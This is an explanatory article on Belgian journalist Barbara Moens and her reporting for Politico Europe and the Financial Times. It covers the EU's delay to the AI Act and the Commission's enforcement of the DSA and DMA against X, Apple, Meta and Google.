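# Barbara Moens: reporting on EU technology policy, from Politico Europe to the Financial Times

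## Career and beats, from De Tijd to the Financial Times

Barbara Moens is a Belgian journalist who covers EU technology, digital policy and competition for the Financial Times. She works in Brussels, where the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes the bloc's laws and enforces its competition and digital rules. She therefore reports largely on the Commission and the companies it regulates, many of them American. Until the end of 2024, she was chief EU correspondent at Politico Europe, the Brussels-based sister of the American political news outlet. Earlier, she covered Belgian politics for De Tijd, a Dutch-language business newspaper.

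### Studies and first posts

*FT hires Moens to cover competition and tech in Brussels*, a hiring notice on the US business journalism site Talking Biz News, outlines her education. She studied at KU Leuven, Vlerick Business School and the University of Brussels in Belgium, and at the Université de Strasbourg in France. She also attended the Missouri School of Journalism as a Fulbright scholar, on the US government's exchange programme. *Barbara Moens*, her entry in the online staff directory The Org, also lists an internship at the Belgian embassy in Berlin and a job as a student assistant in Strasbourg. It describes the Vlerick course as a programme on digital disruption, the only part of her listed education that plainly concerns technology.

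The two accounts disagree about her master's degrees. Both list one in international relations, but Talking Biz News gives the second as history, while The Org gives it as journalism, from the Erasmushogeschool Brussel (a university college). The Org lists history as bachelor's-level study at KU Leuven and the Université Marc Bloch. Marc Bloch merged into the Université de Strasbourg in 2009, so its name is not another discrepancy. The Org's version is somewhat more likely because it ties each degree to a school, and a short notice could easily turn history studies into a master's in history. It remains unconfirmed without a record from the schools themselves.

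The Org lists Moens's first reporting job as political reporter at Mediafin. Mediafin publishes De Tijd, so this is the same job that other biographies describe as covering Belgian politics for the paper. Neither account gives dates for it.

Moens has also taught journalism at the Dutch-speaking Vrije Universiteit Brussel, where The Org lists her as a visiting lecturer on the master's programme. She was still teaching there when the Financial Times hired her.

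### Trade and transatlantic politics at Politico

At Politico Europe, Moens was a reporter, senior trade correspondent and chief EU correspondent. The Org also lists three dates, November 2019, November 2021 and October 2023, without matching them to jobs. Presumably she joined in 2019, moved to the trade post two years later and became chief EU correspondent in October 2023.

Trade reporters are well placed to watch the EU, because member states have handed trade policy over to it almost entirely. The Commission negotiates for all 27 of them, and the European Parliament must consent to most agreements. When the US subsidises its own manufacturers or puts tariffs on European goods, the official response has to come from the EU.

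Her most widely circulated story of those years was about a quarrel of this kind. Politico published it on 24 November 2022 as "Europe accuses US of profiting from war". CheeLinks, an index of news links, gives the byline as Moens, Jakob Hanke Vela and Jacopo Barigazzi. Its entry has a slightly different headline, *Europe accuses US of profiteering from the Ukraine war*, but links to the same article.

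Russia had invaded Ukraine nine months earlier, and Europe was heading into winter short of Russian gas. The three reporters described senior European officials as furious with the Biden administration over both the war and the Inflation Reduction Act. A senior EU official said that "the country that is most profiting from this war is the US", because it was selling more gas, at higher prices, and more weapons. Other outlets picked up the remark, which appears in DeCamp (2022), *Furious With Biden, Europe Says US Is Profiting Off Ukraine War*. The Inflation Reduction Act, an American law of August 2022, subsidised green industries and, among other measures, gave buyers a tax credit for electric cars assembled in North America. European governments feared that it would draw factories across the Atlantic. The same official spoke of "a historic juncture", with trade disruption from the subsidies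 adding to the energy shock.

The article did not name the official. The Western Journal, a conservative American site that relayed the story, fairly noted that the reporting relied extensively on unnamed sources. Anonymity is common in Brussels, where an official who attacks an ally on the record may be taken to speak for the whole institution. But it means readers cannot tell which institution the angry senior official worked for, or whether they had any hand in policy towards Washington.

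Other sources besides that person support the account of the quarrel. A day later the Associated Press reported the same anger at the subsidies and the threat of a trade dispute (Casert, 2022, *Europeans furious about Joe Biden’s Inflation Reduction Act*). The following week *Transatlantic Woes* (Balfour, 2022), a commentary from the think tank Carnegie Europe, treated friction over the war, economic nationalism and China as an established fact, and argued that the two sides could not cooperate on security while each looked after itself economically. The accusation of war profits has weaker support. It is good evidence of what a senior official was prepared to tell reporters, but much poorer evidence about the gas market, where private companies sell the American gas and the loss of Russian supply had driven up the price.

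Other outlets took up the accusation that the US was profiting more eagerly than the complaint about subsidies. Business Insider's *Some European officials are accusing the US of profiting* (2022) led with the accusation on 27 November. DeCamp, writing for Antiwar.com, a site opposed to US military intervention, paired the quotation with his own argument that the American-led sanctions on Russia had backfired on Europe. The Western Journal treated the quotation as a sign of a possible rift between Biden and his allies. CheeLinks filed the article under headings that include "The War In Ukraine As a Proxy War". The accusation most likely spread further than objections to the assembly rules for electric cars because a European official had said in one short sentence what critics of American policy on both left and right already believed.

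The subsidy dispute later eased a little. In late December 2022, the US Treasury let cars leased to consumers qualify for a tax credit wherever they were built. In March 2023, the Commission loosened its limits on state aid so that European governments could match some foreign subsidies.

### The move to the Financial Times

Talking Biz News announced that Moens would join the Financial Times in January to cover competition and technology. The notice does not give the year, but other items on the site indicate that it was 2025. A list of recent posts beside Ahmed's *Tamma to cover the macroeconomic and finance for Politico Europe* shows the Moens notice as three days old and *Business Insider hires Brooks as standards editor* (Roush, 2024) as fourteen minutes old. The Business Insider item is dated 23 December 2024, so the Moens notice went up around 20 December 2024.

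On 23 January 2025 The Capitol Forum, a regulatory news company, announced that it had hired Javier Espinoza, until then the Financial Times's EU correspondent for competition and digital policy (*Javier Espinoza Joins Capitol Forum as Europe Executive Editor*, 2025). His beat and the timing of his move also suggest that Moens replaced him, though neither announcement describes her as his successor.

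The Capitol Forum's speaker profile, *Barbara Moens*, lists her field as technology, digital policy and competition at the Financial Times, and as European policymaking and regulation in her previous job at Politico. Two shorter biographies, *Barbara Moens* from the Brussels regulation think tank CERRE and *Barbara Moens* from PubAffairs Bruxelles, give the same current beat, but their wording is identical, so they should count as one source.

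Her articles offer some support for this. The November 2022 story is about trade and relations with Washington, while her Financial Times reporting on a delay to the EU's AI law and on the Commission's investigation of X, Elon Musk's social network, is about technology. But one trade story can't show that she never wrote about technology at Politico, and "policymaking and regulation" is broad enough to include it. The change of subject was also less sharp than the job titles suggest, because in both jobs she has reported on rules made on one side of the Atlantic that companies on the other side resent.

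Moens is not known to have given her own view on AI or its regulation in any interview, panel or podcast. TVmaze's *Barbara Moens* lists a guest of that name on episodes of the Belgian television talk show *De Afspraak* between 2022 and 2025, but has no biography to confirm that she is the journalist. The journalist would be a likely guest for the episodes on a European gas price cap (October 2022) and on Europe's standing after a Brussels summit (March 2025), but a less likely one for the episode whose title concerns the career of the cyclist Rik Van Looy. None of the seven episode titles mentions AI.

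### How the EU makes a law

Most EU laws begin as a proposal from the Commission. Its departments first circulate drafts among themselves, and the commissioners, one from each member state, then adopt a final version. Reporters in Brussels often obtain drafts while they are circulating. These drafts are evidence of what officials are considering, but the commissioners can still change them.

After the Commission adopts a proposal, it sends the text to the European Parliament, whose members EU citizens elect directly, and to the Council, where national ministers sit. Each can amend it. Negotiators for the two then meet, with the Commission present, to agree on a common text, which both must approve before it becomes law. In the Council, approval usually takes a qualified majority, meaning at least 55 per cent of member states representing at least 65 per cent of the EU's population.

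The EU follows the same steps to amend an existing law. If the Commission wants to give companies more time to comply with an obligation than the law allows, it has to propose an amendment and wait for Parliament and Council to pass it.

### The three laws at the centre of her beat

The Digital Markets Act (DMA), the Digital Services Act (DSA) and the AI Act are EU regulations, so they apply directly in every member state without national parliaments having to write them into their own law.

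The DMA is about competition. Under ordinary competition law, the Commission investigates a company after suspected abuse and has to prove harm, which can take years. The DMA instead sets rules in advance for the largest platforms, which it calls gatekeepers. Broadly, the Commission presumes a company is a gatekeeper if it has annual EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion or a market value of at least €75 billion, and runs a service with more than 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU. For instance, gatekeepers may not rank their own products above rivals' in search results, and must let users install apps from outside the gatekeeper's app store. Fines can reach 10 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, or 20 per cent for repeated breaches.

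The DSA sets out how online services must handle illegal content, which is defined in other European and national laws. Services must give people a way to report it, explain their decisions to remove posts, and allow appeals. Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU have heavier duties. They must assess the risks their services create, such as those to elections or children, and take steps to reduce them. They must also undergo outside audits and give researchers access to some of their data. The Commission itself supervises how they meet these heavier duties and can fine them up to 6 per cent of worldwide turnover.

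The AI Act, in force since August 2024, regulates uses of artificial intelligence according to the danger they pose. It bans a few outright, such as social scoring, which means rating people on their behaviour or character in ways that lead to unjustified treatment. It strictly regulates high-risk systems, which can seriously affect health, safety or fundamental rights, such as software that sifts job applications or rates creditworthiness. Makers of these systems have to manage the risks, document how the systems work, and design them so that a human can oversee them. Most other systems face light duties or none, though chatbot makers, for example, have to make clear to users that they are dealing with a machine.

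A separate part of the law covers general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, which can do many different tasks. Their developers must publish a summary of the training data and have a policy for respecting copyright. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce "systemic" risks. The Commission enforces this part, and national authorities enforce most of the rest. Under the law's original timetable, the bans applied from February 2025, the duties for general-purpose models from August 2025, and most of the rules for high-risk systems from August 2026.

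## Reporting the delay to the EU AI Act

On 7 November 2025, Moens reported in the Financial Times that the Commission was considering pausing parts of the AI Act. Most of the rules for high-risk systems were due to apply less than nine months later. The newspaper had seen a draft of part of the digital omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws that the Commission planned to adopt on 19 November. The Irish Times published a syndicated copy of her article as *EU set to water down landmark AI Act* (2025).

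### The draft, the official and the spokesperson

The measures reported in the article came from the draft. Companies that broke the rules for high-risk systems would have a one-year grace period without penalties. Makers of generative AI systems already on the market would get a one-year pause. Fines for breaking the law's transparency rules, which help people know when they are dealing with AI or its output, would start only in August 2027. The AI Office, the Commission's AI department, would take over more enforcement from national authorities.

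The claim about Washington came from an unnamed senior EU official, who said Brussels had been "engaging" with the Americans over changes to its digital laws, including the AI Act. Officials also cautioned that the draft could change before 19 November.

A Commission spokesperson confirmed much less on the record, saying that the Commission was discussing possible delays to "targeted parts of the AI Act" and remained "fully behind" the law. *EU considers weakening landmark AI Act amid pressure from Trump* (Nolan, 2025), published in Fortune the same day, carried a similar statement from the spokesperson Thomas Regnier, who added that the Commission had taken no formal decision. He did not confirm any of the four measures.

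In places the article went further than this evidence. In the opening sentence of the syndicated copy, the Commission "is proposing" a pause, but further down it is only "considering" one, which was accurate at the time. The "one-year pause from the laws" for generative AI is also too broad. CMS's *LEAKED* (2025), a law firm's summary, written three days later, of the draft, limits the extra year to the duty to mark AI output so that software can recognise it as synthetic. Moens quoted a phrase from the draft about letting companies adapt "without disrupting the market". In the adopted law, the same phrase concerns only the marking duty, but Nolan's retelling applied it to high-risk systems.

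CMS's summary does not list a grace period for high-risk systems. The summary is short and may describe a different version of the draft, so the omission is weak evidence against Moens's report. But the grace period has less support than the other three measures.

### How much was new

The idea of a delay was at least six months old. DLA Piper (2025), another law firm, wrote on 4 June that reports of a possible postponement had come out in May, and that EU ministers would soon discuss a Polish-led plan to pause the law while technical standards were missing. These standards turn the law's general demands into specific requirements that a company can build to and test against. For example, the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be robust, but a manufacturer needs to know how to measure robustness and how much is enough.

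On 6 June, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told ministers in Luxembourg that the EU "should not rule out postponing some parts" of the law if standards and guidelines were late. CADE's *EU tech chief Virkkunen opens door to AI act implementation delays* (2025) quotes the remark. Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, was "very open" to looking at longer deadlines, as Table.Media's *AI Act* (2025) reported. Virkkunen was more cautious and warned that even discussing a delay would make companies less willing to apply the rules, according to heise's *AI Regulation*.

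Four weeks later the Commission appeared to rule out a delay. "There is no grace period. There is no pause," Regnier told a press conference on 4 July, according to Reuters' *Artificial intelligence rules to go ahead, no pause, EU Commission says* (2025). But *A view from Brussels* (Roccia, 2025), written for the privacy professionals' association IAPP, noted that at about the same time Virkkunen indicated she still had to decide and would do so by late August.

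Other journalists were also covering the story in November. On the day Moens's article appeared, Regnier told reporters at the daily briefing that the omnibus would be the right place to address some of the concerns of industry and member states, according to Bloomberg Law's *EU Commission Could Address AI Act Concerns in Nov. 19 Package* (2025). The specialist press had already reported that a delay was possible. Moens added the delay's likely terms and a senior official's acknowledgement that Brussels was discussing the law with Washington. She also showed that the Commission was now drafting the kind of grace period that its spokesperson had ruled out in July.

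### From the draft to the adopted law

The Commission adopted its proposal on 19 November, as planned. Parliament and Council negotiators reached a provisional deal on 7 May 2026, and Parliament approved the agreed text on 16 June. The record of that vote, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (European Parliament, 2026), confirms that the text corresponds to the final law, so the deal and the law share a column below.

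| Measure | Original AI Act | Draft, as Moens reported it | Proposal, 19 November 2025 | Deal of 7 May 2026 and adopted law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone high-risk systems | Rules apply from 2 August 2026 | One-year grace period | Six months after standards or other support are ready; 2 December 2027 at the latest | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products | Rules apply from 2 August 2027 | No separate date | Twelve months after standards or other support are ready; 2 August 2028 at the latest | 2 August 2028 |
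| Marking of output by generative AI already on the market | 2 August 2026 | One-year pause | 2 February 2027 | 2 December 2026 |
| Fines under the transparency rules | No special delay | Delayed until August 2027 | No special delay | No special delay |
| AI Office | Enforces the rules for general-purpose models | More central enforcement | Also supervises many systems built on those models or part of very large platforms | Same, with exceptions for national authorities |

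The high-risk rules changed most between the draft and the proposal. Under the draft's grace period, companies would have had legal duties from August 2026 but faced no penalties for a year. The Commission instead proposed to delay the duties until it had confirmed that standards or other support were available. In *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a briefing from the Parliament's research service, Niestadt (2026) describes how the Council and two parliamentary committees rejected this condition in March 2026 and asked for fixed dates. They chose the latest dates that the Commission's proposal allowed.

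The result is a delay of 16 months for stand-alone systems, such as recruitment software, and 12 months for AI in products such as lifts and toys. Companies now know the dates, which no longer depend on when the standards are ready. Unless the EU changes the law again, the rules will apply on those dates even if the standards are late again.

For generative AI, the extra time shrank at almost every stage. The draft gave providers a year, the proposal gave them six months, and the parliamentary committees wanted three. The European Union's adopted law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), gave them four months, until 2 December 2026. The Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence*, a press release on the final vote of 29 June, gives the same deadline but wrongly describes the period as three months. The extra time applied only to systems on the market before 2 August 2026, and any launched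 later had to comply from the start.

The Commission dropped the delay to fines before publishing the proposal. Niestadt does not list it among the main changes, and the adopted law's amendments to the article on penalties do not include it. The law firm COBALT reminded companies that the wider transparency duties began to apply on 2 August 2026.

Moens's report that the AI Office would become stronger proved the most accurate. The office now supervises AI systems built on a general-purpose model from the same provider, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, and those within very large online platforms and search engines. It can inspect a company's premises, demand access to its systems and impose fines. National authorities keep their role in areas such as law enforcement, border management and finance. This part of the package hardly weakens the act, though companies may well prefer one regulator to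 27.

Parliament and Council also added a ban that was in neither Moens's report nor the Commission's proposal. Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has prohibited AI systems for making child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The amending regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the high-risk rules would otherwise have started to apply.

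### Why the Commission proposed a delay

Moens wrote in her opening sentence that the pause came "amid intense pressure from big tech companies and the US government". She also mentioned pressure from European groups and the EU's wish to compete with the US and China, but headline writers focused mainly on American pressure. The Irish Times used the phrase "after pressure from big tech" in its headline. Mukherjee and Meijer (2025) reported the proposal for Reuters in *EU to delay 'high risk' AI rules until 2027*, under a headline that ended "after Big Tech pushback". "Amid" and "after" do not strictly mean that the pressure caused the delay, but most readers will infer that it did.

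Alphabet, Meta and other American companies had urged the Commission in the summer to delay the law by years, and the Trump administration was openly hostile to European regulation of AI. TechRepublic's *EU Considers Delaying Key AI Act Rules* reports that the Commission confirmed "constant contacts" with Washington but insisted that lawmaking was not for a third country to decide. The effect of these contacts is much less clear. "Engaging" could mean explaining a proposal to the Americans or negotiating its contents with them. Neither the explanatory memorandum to the proposal nor the reasons given in the adopted law mention American pressure, though neither would be expected to.

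European companies wanted a delay as well. Citizen Digital's *EU sticks with timeline for Artificial Intelligence rules*, a Reuters report from July 2025, names the French AI developer Mistral and the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML alongside the Americans. On 3 July, nearly 50 heads of large European companies asked for a two-year halt to certain obligations in an open letter, which Agence Europe covered in *Despite appeal from industry, European Commission not opening door*. Airbus, Lufthansa and Mercedes-Benz also wanted a two-year pause. Since American and European companies asked for much the same thing, it is impossible to tell from the delay alone whose lobbying worked.

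CCIA Europe, a trade association whose members include Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta, asked for the same fixed dates for the high-risk rules that the final law adopted. But the Commission had already proposed those dates as the latest possible ones. The association also wanted six more months for marking AI output, and lawmakers cut the time instead. In March 2026, several business organisations asked for AI in products already covered by sectoral laws to be regulated under those laws. The adopted law does this for machinery, which probably matters more to European manufacturers than to Silicon Valley.

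The best-documented explanation for the delay is that the technical standards were late, which the syndicated copy of Moens's article never mentions. In its memorandum, reproduced in the Riigikantselei's *Euroopa Komisjoni digiõiguse lihtsustamise Omnibus pakett* (2025), a file from Estonia's Government Office, the Commission cited the lack of standards and delays in appointing national authorities as reasons for the change. Parliament and Council repeated both reasons in the law. Virkkunen had made the same argument about standards in June, before the European chief executives sent their letter. Although officials would naturally rather blame missing standards than admit to giving way, the argument closely fits the Commission's first design, which tied the start of the rules to the arrival of standards. The Commission had no need to do that if it only wanted to placate Washington.

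Late standards cannot explain the whole package, however. They have little to do with the proposals to drop companies' duty to ensure that staff understand AI and to simplify paperwork for mid-sized firms, which fit the competitiveness agenda better. EU leaders called for a "simplification revolution" in the Budapest declaration of November 2024, before Trump returned to office, and the Commission has since proposed omnibus packages on subjects from agriculture to chemicals. Niestadt reports the Commission's estimates that changing the staff-training duty would save businesses about €223 million a year, more than the €68 million to €204 million from delaying the high-risk rules.

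Late standards are therefore most likely the main reason for the high-risk delay, and the competitiveness agenda the reason for much of the rest. Lobbying may still have affected the timing. In July the Commission publicly refused a pause, even though it already knew the standards were behind schedule. Pressure from companies and Washington could have made it more willing to change course, but so could another four months without the standards, and the evidence does not distinguish between these explanations.

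### The civil-society objection

Shortly before the proposal came out, civil-society groups and trade unions called on the Commission to halt any attempt to reopen the AI Act and other digital-rights laws. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, later described the omnibus as "an unprecedented attack on digital rights". Together with the German group LobbyControl, it objected to the delay to the high-risk rules and the loss of a registration duty, among other things. Under the original law, a company that sells AI for a sensitive use but decides that its system is not high-risk must still enter it in an EU database. Without that entry, outsiders would find it harder to learn of the company's decision and challenge it.

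The Commission replied in its memorandum that the amendments did not affect which systems the law covered or what it required of them, so it expected no change in the law's effect on fundamental rights. It also declined to carry out an impact assessment, a formal study of a proposal's likely effects. It argued that the changes were "technical in nature" and left no real policy options to compare.

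Both answers are weak. Parliament and Council went on to choose between quite different options, including fixed and movable dates. The delay also affects which systems the law covers. High-risk systems already on the market when the rules start to apply are generally exempt until their makers significantly change the design. A recruitment tool launched in autumn 2027 would have had to comply under the old timetable, but under the new one its maker can keep selling it unchanged after December 2027 without meeting the high-risk requirements. Systems intended for public authorities have a separate deadline of August 2030, but a private employer's recruitment software has none.

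The critics did better on registration. The Council and the parliamentary committees both restored a simplified registration duty, and the adopted law removes only two items from the information that companies must submit. On the delay, the critics won only the shorter period for marking AI output. When negotiators reached a deal in May 2026, critics were still accusing Europe of caving in to Big Tech, according to Reuters' *EU countries, lawmakers clinch provisional deal on watered-down AI rules* (2026).

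## Reporting on enforcement against US technology companies

The Commission can delay a fine under the DMA or DSA on its own, because it decides when to close a case. To delay the AI Act's high-risk rules, it had to publish a proposal and wait eight months for it to become law. A company can challenge a fine in court, but neither Parliament nor Council votes on its timing. Such delays are also harder to report, because news of an unannounced fine usually comes from officials who insist on anonymity, whereas Moens had a leaked draft of the AI Act changes.

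The DMA puts slightly more pressure on the Commission to be punctual. The Commission "shall endeavour" to decide within 12 months of opening a case, according to *Chapter 5 (Art. 20 - 43)*, a copy of the law's enforcement articles published by the compliance firm Prighter. It can miss this target without losing the case. The DSA has no target. When the Commission opened its first DSA case, against X, in December 2023, it wrote that the length would depend on the case's complexity, the company's cooperation and how the company used its rights of defence, according to a copy of the announcement from CDE Almería, a Spanish university's EU documentation centre. Outsiders can hardly measure any of these, so they can't tell whether a DSA case is late after 20 months, though a DMA case of that age would be.

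The difference is smaller in practice. The Commission took about 13 months to fine Apple and Meta under the DMA, but it took almost 28 months to fine Google, which was longer than it took to fine X under the DSA.

### The stalled investigation of X

In mid-July 2025 Moens and her colleague Henry Foy reported in the Financial Times that the Commission had stalled one of its investigations of X while it tried to conclude a trade deal with the US. The Irish Times republished the article as *Brussels stalls probe into Elon Musk's X amid US trade talks*. A year earlier the Commission had preliminarily found that X was breaking the DSA through deceptive design and by giving outsiders too little access to its data. The Commission had been expected to make a decision before the summer recess, but three officials familiar with the matter told the reporters that it would not. One said, "It's all tied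 up," and the officials thought a decision would probably follow once the outcome of the trade talks was clearer.

Trump had announced a 20 per cent tariff on EU goods in April, then cut it to 10 per cent to allow time for talks. The weekend before the article appeared, he threatened to raise it to 30 per cent from 1 August. The Commission was trying to avert that increase while preparing to fine a company owned by Musk. Trump and Musk had fallen out by then, but Trump had compared European fines on American technology companies to "overseas extortion".

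The Commission replied that the case was ongoing and that its enforcement was "independent of the current ongoing negotiations". This denied the link to trade but not the missed date. All three officials confirmed the missed date, so it is better supported than the link to trade. Moens and Foy based that link on the officials' expectation of what would come first and one short quotation.

On 12 August, Newman (2025), a journalist at the regulatory news service MLex, offered a different explanation in *EU's X investigation under DSA delayed by procedures, not politics*. Newman acknowledged the general view that the Commission wanted to appease Trump, but attributed its caution to concern about getting the procedures right in its first major DSA case. This is plausible, because X was likely to appeal and the Commission could have lost the case over a procedural mistake. But both explanations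 could be true, since officials who needed more time anyway had little reason to rush out a fine during tariff talks.

Later events give each account some support. Trump and the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, struck a trade deal in late July. If the talks had been the only obstacle, the Commission could have fined X soon afterwards, but it waited until December. But Trump was threatening new tariffs over digital rules by the end of August, and fear of his reaction delayed another case. Bloomberg Law's *Google's Adtech Fine Delayed as EU Frets Over Trump Backlash* (2025) reported that regulators had planned to fine Google on 1 September over its advertising technology, under ordinary competition law, until senior figures outside the competition team grew worried about the fine's timing and severity. The Commission fined Google €2.95 billion later that week. This delay makes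 it more likely that trade also affected the timing of the X decision. However, Google's fine was delayed by only days, and X's came more than four months after the trade deal, so procedure probably explains a good part of the wait.

The Commission fined X €120 million on 5 December 2025, the first penalty under the DSA. It objected to X's paid blue checkmarks, which can make an account look verified when X has not properly checked who is behind it. It also found that X's public archive of advertisements was inadequate and that X obstructed researchers seeking access to public data. The Commission gave X 60 working days to propose a solution for the checkmarks and 90 to fix the other problems, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*.

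The Financial Times called the penalty lower than expected in an article that The Irish Times republished as *EU fines Elon Musk's X €120m for transparency violations*. The republished copy names no author, so there is no basis for crediting it to Moens. Based on the article's figures, the fine appears less lenient than it looked. Analysts expected X to earn about €2 billion that year, and the DSA's 6 per cent ceiling would be €120 million. The fine was low only if the Commission could also count Musk's other businesses, which an official suggested it had considered. Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, said that the Commission was "not here to impose the highest fines".

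The fine shows that the Commission had not traded the case away. Within days of the July story, Windwehr (2025), in *Enforcement of EU's Tech Laws Should Not Be Traded Away*, had warned against concluding that it had, noting that delaying the announcement of a fine is not the same as abandoning enforcement. She was more worried that a delay during trade talks would strengthen the American argument that such fines are trade barriers. The fine does not explain why the Commission missed its summer date, and the newspaper gave both explanations in its December report without choosing between them.

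It also settled only the less sensitive part of the case. The Commission was still investigating how X handled illegal content, and in January 2026 it opened another case about Grok, the AI chatbot built into X (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). Users had been asking Grok to undress people in photographs, including children. Vergnolle's *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (2026) cites a count of at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. In December 2026, Vergnolle still treated the investigation as a test of whether the Commission could enforce the law at all.

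X appealed the fine to the EU's General Court in February 2026, according to The Record's *Musk and X launch legal appeal against EU's record €120 million fine*. It also moved to comply, and in July the Commission accepted its plan to fix the violations, according to AFP's *EU accepts X's plan to fix digital content violations* (2026). Two months later, the US Justice Department applied to support X in court. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier responded that the Commission had "a solid case", as Cook and Chan (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *EU vows to defend its stand against X*.

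### Lobbying and the two interviews

Moens also reported Meta's confirmation that its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had raised the DMA with Trump. In April, *Zuckerberg Tries to Enlist Trump in Fight Against Meta EU Ruling* (Schechner and Mackrael, 2025) had already described how Meta executives were pressing US trade officials to fight an expected fine. But a company's confirmation is stronger evidence than an anonymous account, and this one showed that the lobbying had reached the president. It does not show that Zuckerberg changed Trump's mind, since the administration had its own reasons to dislike European regulation.

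Moens's interview with Teresa Ribera, the Commission's executive vice-president in charge of competition, appeared at the end of August 2025. The Irish Times published it as *Stand up to Trump on Big Tech, says EU antitrust chief* (2025). That week Trump had threatened tariffs and export controls against countries whose digital taxes or rules "discriminate" against the US. Ribera said the EU must be ready to walk away from the trade deal if he carried out such threats. "We cannot be subject to the will of a third country," she said. She argued that American companies made great profits in Europe and had to obey the same laws as everyone else. The article also reported, citing people involved in the trade talks, that the US had asked for changes to the EU's digital rules.

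Von der Leyen had praised the same deal for bringing "stability and predictability". Ribera said that the EU's negotiators had been "nice" and doubted that its promises to buy American energy and weapons could work, because the Commission buys neither. The interview is therefore good evidence of a difference in tone at the top of the Commission. It is weaker evidence of what the Commission would do. Ribera promised that Trump's threats would not hold back investigations, but days later Bloomberg reported that colleagues outside her department had paused the Google advertising fine.

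Andrew Puzder, who became US ambassador to the EU that September, soon put the American case in an interview with the Financial Times. Shea (2025) quotes the interview at length in *US renews criticism of EU's markets legislation*, published in the state-owned China Daily. Puzder accepted that Europe had "every right to legislate as it chooses", but said that no American president could tolerate infringements of Americans' fundamental rights or of the rights of American companies. He said the two sides would have to establish that the DMA and DSA did no such thing, or else change them. According to heise's *Trump's EU ambassador demands change to EU rules*, he added that the US would object even to laws that looked neutral if Europe meant them to hurt foreign competitors. Virkkunen had already responded to Trump's threat in early September of further tariffs over digital rules, saying that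 the DMA and DSA were "sovereign legislations" that applied equally to all online operators in the EU.

In December, shortly before the Commission announced X's fine, Puzder went further and told Bloomberg Television that only American companies had received substantial fines, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Ambassador Slams EU Tech Rules as Musk's X Hit With Fine* (2025). He was right about the DMA and DSA, under which the Commission had fined Apple and Meta and was about to fine X. But Ireland's regulator had fined the Chinese-owned TikTok €530 million under European privacy law that May.

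The two sides mostly disagree about what counts as discrimination. The DMA applies to companies based on their size and number of users, and most companies that large are American. Windwehr argues that this reflects who dominates digital markets, not an attempt to protect European industry. The fines alone cannot settle the question, because a neutral law could produce the same fines as a targeted one. A European company of similar size that the Commission had spared would be better evidence of discrimination, but Puzder named none in either interview.

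### Apple and Meta

The Commission issued the first DMA fines in April 2025, €500 million for Apple and €200 million for Meta. Fortune (2025) explains that Apple had stopped app developers from directing customers to cheaper deals outside its App Store. Meta had made Facebook and Instagram users choose between paying a subscription and agreeing to personalised advertising. The DMA requires a third option, an equivalent service that uses less personal data. According to Platformer's *Everything Mark Zuckerberg has gotten from Donald Trump so far*, Meta objected that the ruling undermined the whole law.

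In October 2025 Moens reported that Apple and Meta were close to settling their EU antitrust cases. MLex's *Antitrust Press Round-Up Europe* (2025) says the cases concerned Apple's App Store policy and Meta's "pay or consent" model. Both companies had already been fined, so the talks were about changes that would spare them further penalties for continuing to break the rules. Fakti's *Apple and Meta close to settling two EU antitrust cases* (2025), a Bulgarian summary of the story, puts those possible penalties at up to 5 per cent of average daily worldwide revenue. European officials were optimistic about settling with Meta, which confirmed that talks were continuing, but nobody had made a final decision.

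Later events largely supported the report on Meta. The company now offers a free service with less personalised advertisements that users cannot skip. Kirkwood (2026) wrote in *Reviewing European Antitrust Activity in 2025*, for the website Tech Policy Press, that this "seems to have satisfied the Commission". The outcome for Apple is less clear. The Financial Times reported in January 2026 that both companies had changed their business models to meet the Commission's concerns. In spring 2026, however, MLex wrote that the biggest and longest-running inquiries into Google and Apple had yet to conclude. Apple was also still demanding that the EU scrap the DMA.

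Meta changed its product even though it had enlisted the American government against the ruling, which counts against the idea that its appeal to Washington worked. The appeal may have won it a smaller fine, as Kirkwood notes many people speculated at the time. Both penalties were far below the DMA's ceiling of 10 per cent of worldwide turnover, but no published evidence shows how much the Commission would have fined the companies under a friendlier American president.

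### Google's fine as a test

Google would probably have been the company to benefit if American pressure had stopped enforcement. The Commission began investigating Google under the DMA in March 2024 and told the company in March 2025 that it appeared to be breaking the law. After that, the case seemed to stop. Kirkwood (2026) recounts in *The High Stakes Behind the EU's €890M Google DMA Fine* that Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, said the DMA accounted for "90% of the problems" in trade negotiations between the US and the EU.

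In spring 2026 the German newspaper Handelsblatt and The Capitol Forum reported that von der Leyen had personally halted a fine in the billions that the Commission had planned to announce in March. heise's *Halt of Google fine?* describes the uproar that followed. The European Parliament called for the Commission to finish its DMA cases without political considerations, and more than 30 organisations wrote to von der Leyen. The Open Markets Institute, the anti-monopoly group behind the letter, published it in *Over 30 Civil Society Orgs Express 'Grave Concern'*. The letter warned that shelving the fine "would reward US coercion".

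On 25 May Reuters' *EU plans to fine Google high triple-digit million euro sum, Handelsblatt reports* (2026) relayed a new report that the fine would come before the summer break. The Commission fined Google €890 million on 23 July, before the break, in the largest DMA penalty so far. According to the European Commission's *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act* (2026), €460 million was for displaying Google's own shopping, hotel, transport and sports results more prominently than those of rivals, and €430 million was for restricting app developers who wanted to direct customers to offers outside its Play store. The Commission gave Google 60 days to comply. Google's president of global affairs, Kent Walker, called the result "product degradation" and blamed "self-serving complainants", according to McNeil (2026), in *EU strikes Google with $1 billion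 fine in major crackdown*.

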